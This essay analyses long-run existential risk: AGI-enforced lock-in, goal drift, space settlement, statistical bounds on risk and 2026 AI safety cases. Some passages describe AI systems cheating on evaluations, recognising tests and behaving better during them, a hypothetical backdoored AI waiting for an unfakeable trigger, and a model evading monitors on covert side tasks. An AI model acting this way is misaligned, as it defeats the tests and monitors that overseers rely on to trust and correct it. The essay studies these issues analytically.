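An institution can't pursue a goal for long unless it has a precise record of it. Writing is a poor record, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about gene editing. An institution with AGI could instead store whole minds, such as emulations of its founders' brains or AI systems that had discussed a huge number of difficult cases with the founders. Later generations could start up one of these minds and ask it about cases the founders never considered.

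Digital error correction would keep the stored minds intact. Suppose each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of flipping, and a computer compares all the copies once a year and resets them to the majority value. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip in the same year. The chance of that is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 3 in a million.

The next table applies the same method to a mind that takes up 10^15 bits, stored for a billion years.

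| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong, per bit per year | Damage after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Half the bits are wrong, as if somebody had chosen them at random |
| 3 | 3 in a million | The same |
| 9 | 1 in 8 trillion | About 0.01% of the bits are wrong |
| 21 | 1 in 3 × 10^27 | A 1 in 2,900 chance that even one bit is wrong |

Each additional pair of copies makes errors roughly 250 times rarer, so the number of copies needed grows slowly as the required reliability rises. Better codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by doing each step on several machines and taking the most common answer. The hardware needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles it.

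The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. If all 21 copies were in one building, a meteorite that hit it would destroy them all, so the institution would have to store them all over the Earth and replace any that were lost. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

### Goal drift

Error correction prevents accidental changes to a file, but it can't prevent an AI's values from shifting as the AI learns, because the computer is working correctly when that happens. An AI that enforces a weapons ban for a million years will have to learn about weapons, people and places that its founders never imagined. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, some of this learning might change them. A goal can also become unclear. For example, an AI told to protect people would have to decide whether an emulated brain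 is a person.

Finnveden and colleagues propose several ways for an institution to stay on course even if some of its AI systems drift.

- Whenever an important new question comes up, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI and tell it only what it needs to know to judge the case.
- It could brief several copies in different ways, then let them argue until they agree.
- It could frequently reset AI systems that do routine work. Those that need long experience could work under supervisors that have had less exposure to whatever might change them.
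- It could put decisions to a vote among many systems with slightly different histories.

Voting works well against random drift. If each of eleven systems has an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority has drifted is only 0.03%. But if some argument would persuade any system exposed to it, eleven votes are no better than one. Resetting the systems helps only until somebody repeats the argument.

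As a last resort, the institution could keep its AI systems away from such arguments, even if that meant stopping all progress in philosophy. It could also stop the development of new technology, so that fewer new situations arose. Both measures would make its goals more stable, but a civilisation without new technology might never be able to leave the Earth and would be less prepared for unforeseen dangers.

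There might also be less freedom to choose a goal than the argument suggests. If careful moral reflection always leads to the same conclusions, only institutions that refuse to reflect could keep different values. Finnveden and colleagues hope few would refuse.

### Checking loyalty

New AI systems would have to pass tests before the institution relied on them. Testers could put a system through thousands of simulated crises in which it had a chance to betray the institution. If the testers were at least as capable as the system, they should notice any clue it could use to tell a test from a real crisis.

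A disloyal system might still wait for a signal that its testers couldn't fake. For example, it could behave perfectly until it saw the factors of a number too large for anybody to factor at the time of the test. The institution could supervise any system that received such an unprecedented input, or examine the system's internal computations for signs of a plan. Testers might even be able to edit its beliefs to make it sure that nobody was testing it.

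These checks only work if people or AI systems can understand a complex artificial mind. When Finnveden and colleagues wrote, a team at OpenAI had worked out in detail how a small part of one neural network functioned, which took a great deal of labour. They think many copies of an AGI could do this for a whole network. That is plausible, but the AI doing the checking would have to be trustworthy. METR had trouble with AI systems cheating during its tests in 2026, which shows that current systems are far from that standard.

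Each improvement to the AI would make it uncertain again whether the risk is low, because the new system might be more capable than its testers. The institution could improve the AI in small steps and assign several testers to each new system, or it could stop improving its AI, which is safer only if nobody else can build a better one.

### Disasters and rebellions

Natural disasters would be a minor threat to a civilisation run by AI. The AI systems couldn't catch diseases, and with nuclear power or stored fuel they could keep running for years without sunlight. Complex life on Earth will probably die out in one to two billion years as the sun grows hotter, but that leaves plenty of time to move elsewhere.

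People are harder to guard against. In principle, the institution could assign a loyal AI to watch each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion a year. Computing prices have fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so such a system could become affordable.

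Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need to go that far. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. Their main worry here is cybersecurity, since a world that depended on one system might be open to a worldwide hack that a more divided world would survive.

### How confident the authors are

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but are less certain of those about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't identify and rule out every source of drift.

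Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so even if it stopped all growth and invention. Over billions or trillions of years, it would have to travel through space and might encounter aliens or unpredictable physical events. Aliens are the most likely to upset a stable society, though models suggest that humanity won't see any for billions of years. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, and they regard a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust.

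These probabilities are high for such an extraordinary claim, but too low by themselves to support the conclusion that existential risk would be near zero. Suppose such an institution has a 60% chance of working, and humanity would otherwise face a 1% risk every century. Even if a working institution removed all the risk, the chance of surviving a million years would be about 60%.

The institution's founders wouldn't have to design it to last a million years at the first attempt. They might first make it secure for a few decades, then use that time to make it secure for centuries. As with existential risk, if its chance of failing halved every century, it could have a good chance of lasting forever, although most of the risk of failure would fall in the early years.

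### The price of stability

These methods could work whether or not the goal is good. They could preserve a ban on engineered pathogens, a system of democratic elections, the worship of one religion or the wishes of a dead dictator. An institution that can enforce a weapons ban for millions of years can therefore enforce bad values for just as long.

*AGI and Lock-in* says that a feature of the future is locked in once its long-run outcome, previously uncertain, has become much more predictable. In *The Precipice*, Ord defines locked-in things as those that are almost impossible to change. A society that could still change its mind, but probably won't because it has already thought hard about its values, counts as locked in by the first definition but not necessarily by Ord's.

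Lock-in could also happen without anyone trying to control the distant future. If AGI makes technology and politics move much faster, rulers may want a far more stable system just to stay safe during their own lifetimes. Once they have set up inspectors, loyal AI and central enforcement, making the system last a thousand times longer may take little extra effort.

An institution could instead resist every kind of change except a few that its founders approve, such as voting or moral reflection. This seems much better than fixing every value, but each approved kind of change could also end the protection. For example, voters could use their power to correct bad laws to repeal a good weapons ban. The founders could make the ban permanent and leave everything else open, but a permanent ban needs an enforcer that nobody can overthrow, so they would also have to set the right limits on the enforcer's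 power.

### Is survival all that matters?

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by Forethought, argues against Bostrom's maxipok rule, which tells people acting for the good of all to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. The paper argues that survival and avoiding existential catastrophe are not the only things that matter for the long-term future.

In the paper's main example, terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and less cultural diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. To compare the options, let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the value of the future if humanity avoids it. The government changes expected value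 by

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀),

where 0 marks the world without the government and 1 the world with it. If the future is worth 100 without the government, this comes to

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

Under Maxipok, the government is the better choice because only the gain of 1 counts. With these numbers, the government's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks only if the original risk were above 5%.

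The example depends on the danger lasting only one century. Suppose bioterrorism instead carried a 1% risk in every century, and all other dangers together carried 0.01%. In Ord's simple model, the future is then worth about 98 centuries without the government and about 9,500 with it, even after the 5% loss. The argument is therefore strongest when a less drastic measure would soon remove the danger anyway, and weakest when only lock-in can keep the risk low.

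Defenders of maxipok can reply that the future will almost certainly be either very good or nearly worthless, so a loss of 5% is unrealistic. One reason is that any decent civilisation might gradually discover what is right and act on it. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that a dictator might learn what is right and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments. A second reason is that value might have a ceiling that any reasonably happy civilisation would almost reach. But it's hard to believe that suffering has a similar limit, so futures could still differ greatly in how bad they are. A third is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary uses. Even then, if different groups divided up space and only some used it well, the result could fall anywhere between the two extremes.

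These answers are convincing enough to undermine maxipok as a strict rule. The paper also considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, a judgement it doesn't derive from data. It recommends delaying or improving permanent decisions, for instance by putting expiry dates in treaties on space resources and preventing any one country or company from controlling AGI.

### When low extinction risk isn't low existential risk

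Whether lock-in reduces existential risk depends on how much of humanity's potential it destroys. A world government that reduces the future's value by 5% doesn't cause an existential catastrophe, because most of the potential remains. Existential risk would be low under such a government, although people might have had a better future without it. If the government destroys most of the future's value, creating it is itself an existential catastrophe.

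Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction. A permanent institution would cut this to 1 in a million, but has a 20% chance of having terrible values. Total existential risk would then double to 20%, because being stuck with terrible values is also an existential catastrophe. As with surveillance, the total can come near zero only if the chance of a terrible outcome does too.

The hazard rate can obscure this downside. Once a terrible regime has become permanent, a further existential catastrophe is unlikely because one has already happened. People living under such a regime might measure a very low risk of extinction and conclude that they had reached existential security. A claim that risk will be low after lock-in should therefore include the risk of the lock-in itself.

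### Would settling space help?

Humanity might avoid relying on a single permanent institution by spreading out. If ten colonies each had an independent 10% chance of being wiped out in a century, the chance of losing all of them would be

0.1^10 = 1 in 10 billion.

Survivors would also have to resettle the colonies that failed. Otherwise the chance that even one colony lasted 10,000 years would be only about 0.03%. Extra colonies would help much less if a single cause could destroy them all. If a war or hostile AI had a 1% chance per century of doing so, the total risk would be at least 1% per century, however many colonies there were.

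Sagan wrote that every surviving civilisation has to become spacefaring, and Elon Musk gives survival as one of his main reasons for wanting to settle Mars. Thorstad agrees that settlement would greatly reduce natural risks, since asteroids are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But natural risk is a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total existential risk, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could defeat a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for a threat from elsewhere, but people won't build them for millennia, which is too late to keep the time of perils short.

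A defender of settlement can answer that some colonies would deliberately cut themselves off. Religious groups might leave to escape the rest of humanity, and others might isolate themselves to survive a disaster. A hostile AI can't travel by radio to a colony that refuses to receive signals. It could send a probe, but it might have no reason to, and the colony might see the probe coming. If each of 1,000 colonies had an independent 1% chance of surviving this way, at least one would almost certainly survive. With ten colonies, the chance of at least one surviving would be about 10%.

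This reply is strong if there are thousands of distant settlements, but weak if there are only a few in the solar system. A current spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and a colony that needs advanced machinery just to breathe is easier to destroy than a town on Earth. So Thorstad is probably right about the next few centuries, even if settlement would eventually protect humanity from many dangers.

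### Dangers to a whole galaxy

More colonies could also increase the risk. Jordan Stone argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that some dangers could destroy a civilisation of any size, and that any one of its star systems could set them off. One is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself and attacks every inhabited system it finds. Another is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a more stable state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached.

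If each of 100 million star systems had a 1 in a billion chance per century of starting such a catastrophe, the galaxy's chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about 0.005%. To keep the total risk at 1 in a million per century, each system's chance would have to be no higher than 1 in 100 trillion. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end enormous suffering somewhere in the galaxy.

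Stone gives his own guesses about ten possible dangers. These are the four that matter most.

| Danger | Chance that it is real | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation, if it started |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |

If all twenty of his guesses were independent, there would be a 99.6% chance that at least one of the ten dangers is both real and capable of ending a galactic civilisation.

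Lukas Finnveden, the lead author of *AGI and Lock-in*, disputes several of these guesses in a reply to Stone. He thinks an advanced civilisation could find and destroy hostile machines before they became too strong. He also thinks it is less than 50% likely that attackers would have the advantage in space. To destroy something light years away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny area, and the target can avoid this by moving unpredictably. A target ten light years away has 20 years to move, because its light takes ten years to reach the attacker and the attacker's laser takes another ten to reach the target. If the target changed its speed by one metre per second at the start, the beam would miss by about 630,000 kilometres, which is further than the Moon is from the Earth. This would protect a space station better than a planet, which can't easily change course.

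Vacuum decay is harder to dismiss, because nobody could see it coming or stop it. Stone took his 50% partly from a survey, but Finnveden points out that the survey's figure was for whether vacuum decay is possible in principle. The respondents thought it much less likely that technology could cause vacuum decay. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden's counterexample is a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, which physicists can describe but nobody could build, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter.

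Finnveden is right that being possible in principle isn't enough, and his objections lower the total considerably. Without self-replicating machines, superintelligence, aliens and social collapse (a category Finnveden considers too broad), Stone's remaining guesses total 71%. If the chance of a vacuum decay that people could trigger is 10%, the total falls to 48%. Most of the rest comes from very speculative physics, and some of it, such as a collision with another universe, wouldn't become more likely as people settled more planets.

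Even a small chance that colonies destroy each other changes how many colonies it is best to have. In the next table, each colony has a 10% chance per century of being wiped out by a disaster that affects only that colony, and a 1 in a million chance of starting something that destroys them all.

| Colonies | Chance that all are wiped out separately | Chance that one destroys them all | Total risk per century |
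|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | Practically 0 | 63% | 63% |

Six colonies are the safest here, and a thousand are no safer than three.

Finnveden expects people to find a solution if expansion would otherwise be fatal. Interstellar travel is so slow and difficult that very capable AI will probably come first, and AI monitors could travel with the settlers and stop them from endangering everyone else. If monitors made each colony a thousand times less likely to start a catastrophe, the total risk from a million colonies would fall from 63% to 0.1% per century, which is still a thousand times too high for a safe million years.

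Stone would demand much more of such a system. It would have to reach each place no later than the settlers, know every route to a galaxy-wide catastrophe, watch anyone who might be following one, and be impossible to overthrow. He admits that this comes close to describing God and sounds authoritarian. He would postpone interstellar travel until the system was ready, although if a mission left early, faster ships might later catch up with it and bring its settlers under the system.

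Independent colonies therefore don't avoid the problem of lock-in. If attackers have the advantage, the colonies need permanent monitors whose goals never drift. If defenders have the advantage, the colonies are safer from one another, but *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that whoever first settles a star system might then keep it forever. If so, no neighbour could remove a cruel government there.

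## Checking the evidence that the risk is near zero

If a permanent institution or an aligned AI reduced existential risk to 1 in a million per century, the people it protected would still need to verify that it had. One century without an existential catastrophe would be weak evidence, so they would need either a much longer record or a good argument.

### What a quiet record can show

Suppose an event has the same probability p in every period, and n periods pass without it. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a new aircraft lands safely 600 times, we can be 95% confident that its crash rate is below 3 in 600, or 1 in 200. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't establish that from 600 landings.

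To show in this way that existential risk is below 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity would need 30,000 quiet centuries.

| Length of the quiet record | 95% upper bound on the risk per century |
|---|---|
| 81 years (since the first atomic test) | 97% |
| 200,000 years | 1 in 670 |
| 2 million years | 1 in 6,700 |
| 3 million years | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300 million years | 1 in a million |

The first row means that humanity's survival since 1945 would not be very surprising even if nuclear weapons carried a 3.6% risk of extinction every year. Almost everyone thinks the risk is lower than that, but they base this on what they know about arsenals, soot and food rather than on survival alone. The period in the last row is longer than the time since the first dinosaurs.

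### Natural risks, and the problem that only survivors look back

Only natural dangers have a long record. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use fossils showing that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). They consider rates above 1 in 14,000 a year almost impossible, because even at that rate our species would have had only a one in a million chance of lasting this long. They consider rates above 1 in 87,000 a year unlikely, because at that rate the chance is one in ten.

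The second figure comes to about 1 in 870 per century, a little lower than the 1 in 670 in the table because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a cut-off of 10% for it instead of 5%. If we count the whole genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old, the bound falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or 1 in 8,700 per century. That is close to Ord's estimate for all natural risk, but still more than a hundred times too high to establish a risk of 1 in a million per century.

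One objection to this evidence is that scientists can study their own species' fossils only if it has survived, so they will find a record of survival however dangerous their world has been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this matters by adding a further step, such as the development of language or science, that a species must reach before it can ask how dangerous its world has been.

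In their simplest model, this step happens by chance at a constant rate. Suppose it takes a million years on average, while extinction usually comes within a thousand. Nearly every such species would die out before it had any scientists. The rare exceptions would typically develop science within about a thousand years, so their scientists would find a short record of survival. Our record is 200 times longer, which is good evidence that we don't live in such a dangerous world. However slow the step is in this model, the bound only weakens from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 53,000.

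The correction fails if science can't appear early. If science always took exactly 200,000 years, every species with scientists would have survived at least that long whatever the danger, so its record wouldn't be evidence about the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timescale implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million, which doesn't match its own formula). Anyone who accepts that much luck in surviving should also allow for some luck in developing science early. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing of such steps does seem to vary. This is only indirect evidence about the timing of science.

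Other species provide a better check, because their extinction wouldn't have stopped us from existing. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has at most about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out each year. The 18 known mass extinctions of the past 541 million years average one every 30 million years. Both rates are well below the bounds from our own species. It therefore seems well supported that natural extinction risk is low, although this finding doesn't cover unrecoverable collapse or dystopia.

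### Why the record doesn't cover new technology

The bound applies directly only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk since our ancestors faced them. It gives partial information about natural dangers that modern life makes worse. Anyone who claims that natural diseases now carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction every year must also believe that travel, cities and other modern conditions have raised the risk at least fourteenfold. The bound gives no information about dangers that didn't exist in our ancestors' time.

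Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis to show how far man-made risks can exceed natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his lower figure implies a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction in 1962 alone, more than four times the highest yearly rate of natural extinction consistent with the fossil record. A record that started today would soon be out of date too, since according to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, further breakthroughs will probably make still more devastating weapons possible.

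AI has the shortest record of all, and each new model poses a partly new risk. In a discussion of *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns against treating the lack of a disaster so far as a sign that the risk is falling. He expects the true risk to keep rising until a disaster happens, and thinks a record without one offsets this only modestly. The rule of three supports his warning because it assumes a constant rate, so ten safe years with weak models put no limit on the risk from a strong one.

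### A small number is only as good as its argument

People can estimate a very small probability without a long record if they understand the mechanism that produces the event. For example, a lottery ticket with six numbers out of 49 has a 1 in 14 million chance of winning, and anyone can work this out by counting the combinations instead of watching millions of draws. A claim that existential risk is near zero would have to rest on a similar argument, which could be wrong.

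Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what follows. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. A report that calculates a tiny risk has estimated only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument holds. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose experts calculate a risk of one in a billion. Their argument looks very good, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we still think catastrophe unlikely, at one in a thousand. Then

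P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the experts refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. A statistical study of medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three kinds. The calculation can be wrong, as when one team's software for a Mars probe used imperial units and NASA's used metric ones. The model can leave out something important, as when the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb failed to account for a reaction involving lithium. The underlying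 theory can also be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

They apply this to particle colliders, which some people feared might create strange matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions on the Moon, which has survived them. A more detailed version of this argument put the risk from one American collider below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each of its roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

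The argument did have a flaw: it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody could have observed anything else. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound on the risk was even lower, at under one in a trillion per year. Finding an error in a safety argument therefore doesn't show that there is a danger.

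The Large Hadron Collider in Geneva raised the same question about black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10^−40. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. But Mangano and a colleague had also given several independent arguments, as Ord and colleagues recommend. The tiny black holes a collider might make should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then cause detectable damage elsewhere. If they do neither, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

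Doubt about an argument could mean that the true risk is either lower or higher than stated. A stated risk of 50% could be wrong by as much in either direction, but a stated risk of one in a billion can fall only slightly and could rise a great deal. Ord and colleagues argue that the method wouldn't forbid everything, as some worry it would. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and reports deserve to be taken at face value, a stated risk of one in a billion should rise to about one in ten million.

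The weakest part of the method is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails, which nobody knows how to measure. For black holes it may be tiny, since there was little reason to expect a disaster in the first place. But many informed people think the danger from AI is substantial unless somebody shows otherwise. The next table gives the lowest total risk that an argument can establish, however small its own estimate.

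| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 0.1% | Risk if flawed: 1% | Risk if flawed: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

If the last column used Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from unaligned AI, an argument that the risk is 1 in a million would need less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being flawed.

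### What AI developers claimed in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did.

Anthropic's version breaks the case against catastrophic misalignment into numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to evade the company's oversight unnoticed. Another is that the misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about would do little expected harm. Much of the rest depends on the first claim, because having seen no sabotage is reassuring only if the company would have noticed it.

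Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, described the alignment risk of the company's most capable public model as very low. In August, Anthropic raised its rating to "low", which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) linked to the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic repeated the new rating in September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it had become less sure of them. Ord and colleagues recommend this adjustment, though Anthropic expressed it in words rather than numbers.

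The adjustment is hard to use when the risk is given in words. "Low" could mean 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000, and a reader can't multiply it by the number of models a company releases. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected an earlier system card that called the risk "low" in its summary but "very low" in its full text. Without a figure to check these against, a reader could hardly have told which was wrong.

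OpenAI moved towards asking for evidence before training as well as before release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company's August statement that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would wait for "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI also said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening its safeguards at all stages of training. Asking for evidence this early makes sense if a model can do damage before release. But a safety case made before training has to predict the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet, so it will probably be less reliable than one made afterwards.

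### What outsiders could confirm

METR (2026) checked several of these claims when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also thought that several of the supporting claims were weak, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. By the rule of three, four weeks without a catastrophe can't exclude even a 50% chance of one per week, so this evidence helps mainly by showing how the model behaves and what it can't do.

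In a second review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of staff, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found the evidence in the original report inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and other evidence that had appeared since.

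METR had ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1. It combined three tests of its own with benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview that Anthropic provided. It found the model below expert level at research that needs judgement, and probably unable to automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR said it wasn't trying to verify whether the model met any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its work is evidence of what the model can do, but much weaker evidence of what the model would do if it were more capable.

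### Models that recognise tests

An AI may behave better when it notices that it is being tested. METR's main disagreement with the sabotage report was that such awareness might have weakened the alignment tests. Anthropic had discussed the problem in its February risk report. According to Mowshowitz, Opus 4.8 said more often than other recent models that it was being tested. Data from an automated testing tool suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that the tool was wrong. Both measures could miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

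An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a test catches 95% of dangerous models that don't recognise it. A safe model always passes. After one pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.6%. Now suppose that half of all dangerous models can recognise any test and behave well during it. After one pass the chance is still 5.5%, and more tests of the same kind can't lower it below about 5.3%.

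Monitoring models in real use avoids part of this problem if the monitors work. Anthropic found no overt malice or long-term deception by Mythos 5.1 in its internal monitoring. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around safeguards, apparently to finish the user's task. In one test of covert side tasks, though, the model evaded the monitor in up to 22% of attempts. At that rate, three independent attempts would all go unnoticed about 1% of the time. But a model that had found a blind spot could use it every time, and one success would be enough to cause some catastrophes.

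Tests also miss failures that a model isn't hiding. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests hadn't captured, which appeared when its staff began using a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. This is a good way to find mistakes as long as the first one is survivable.

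### How low this evidence can go

METR found significant weaknesses in both of the Anthropic arguments it reviewed. Two reviews are a small sample, and METR accepted both conclusions, but it would be hard to argue that only one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw. One in ten seems a more reasonable guess. If a present model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe when the argument fails, the evidence supports a risk estimate of about 1 in 1,000 per model. For a superintelligence, that chance might be 10% or much more, so evidence of the same quality would support an estimate of 1 in 100 at best.

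These levels are useful for deciding whether to release one model, but they fall far short of what a safe century would require. If developers released six new models a year, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe within a hundred years would be 45%. Current safety arguments also rely on the models' limited abilities, which will stop being true as the models improve.

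More testing alone can't show that the risk is near zero. Suppose an AI answers a billion requests a day, and each carries the same tiny chance of leading to catastrophe. To keep the total risk to 1 in a million per century, that chance would have to be about 1 in 4 × 10^19. To confirm this by the rule of three, testers would need about 10^20 harmless trials, as many requests as the AI would answer in 300 million years.

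Combining independent arguments could provide stronger evidence. If three arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. But if all of them assume that the AI isn't hiding anything, and that assumption has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail stays at about 1%. The most useful combination would be arguments that fail for different reasons, such as one based on the AI's internal computations, one based on limits on what it can physically reach, and one based on a rival group's attempt to make it misbehave.

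Ord and colleagues also suggest checking an argument's predictions about smaller, more common accidents. If a safety case implies that monitors will find about one minor escape from a test environment per year, and they find six in a year, the case is almost certainly wrong. If it were right, a year with six or more escapes would happen only about once in 1,700 years. Passing this check wouldn't prove that a low predicted risk of catastrophe is correct, but the check could expose an unsound case while the accidents are still small.

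### Signs that a claim is unsound

Suppose somebody claims that three layers of protection, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, have cut existential risk to 1 in a billion. A reader who knew nothing about the technology could still reject that number if the claim had any of several faults.

- It has no stated period. A risk of 1 in a million per year is 1 in 10,000 per century, and 1 in a million per day is about 3.6% per century.
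- It covers only dangers that people have already thought of. Mirror life had no entry of its own in Ord's table, which is one reason to keep something like his 1 in 30 for the unforeseen until there is evidence for a lower figure.
- It multiplies the layers together as if they failed independently, when a single event such as a war might defeat all three.
- It makes no allowance for error in the argument. With a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and a 10% risk if there is one, the total is about 1 in 1,000, a million times the stated figure.
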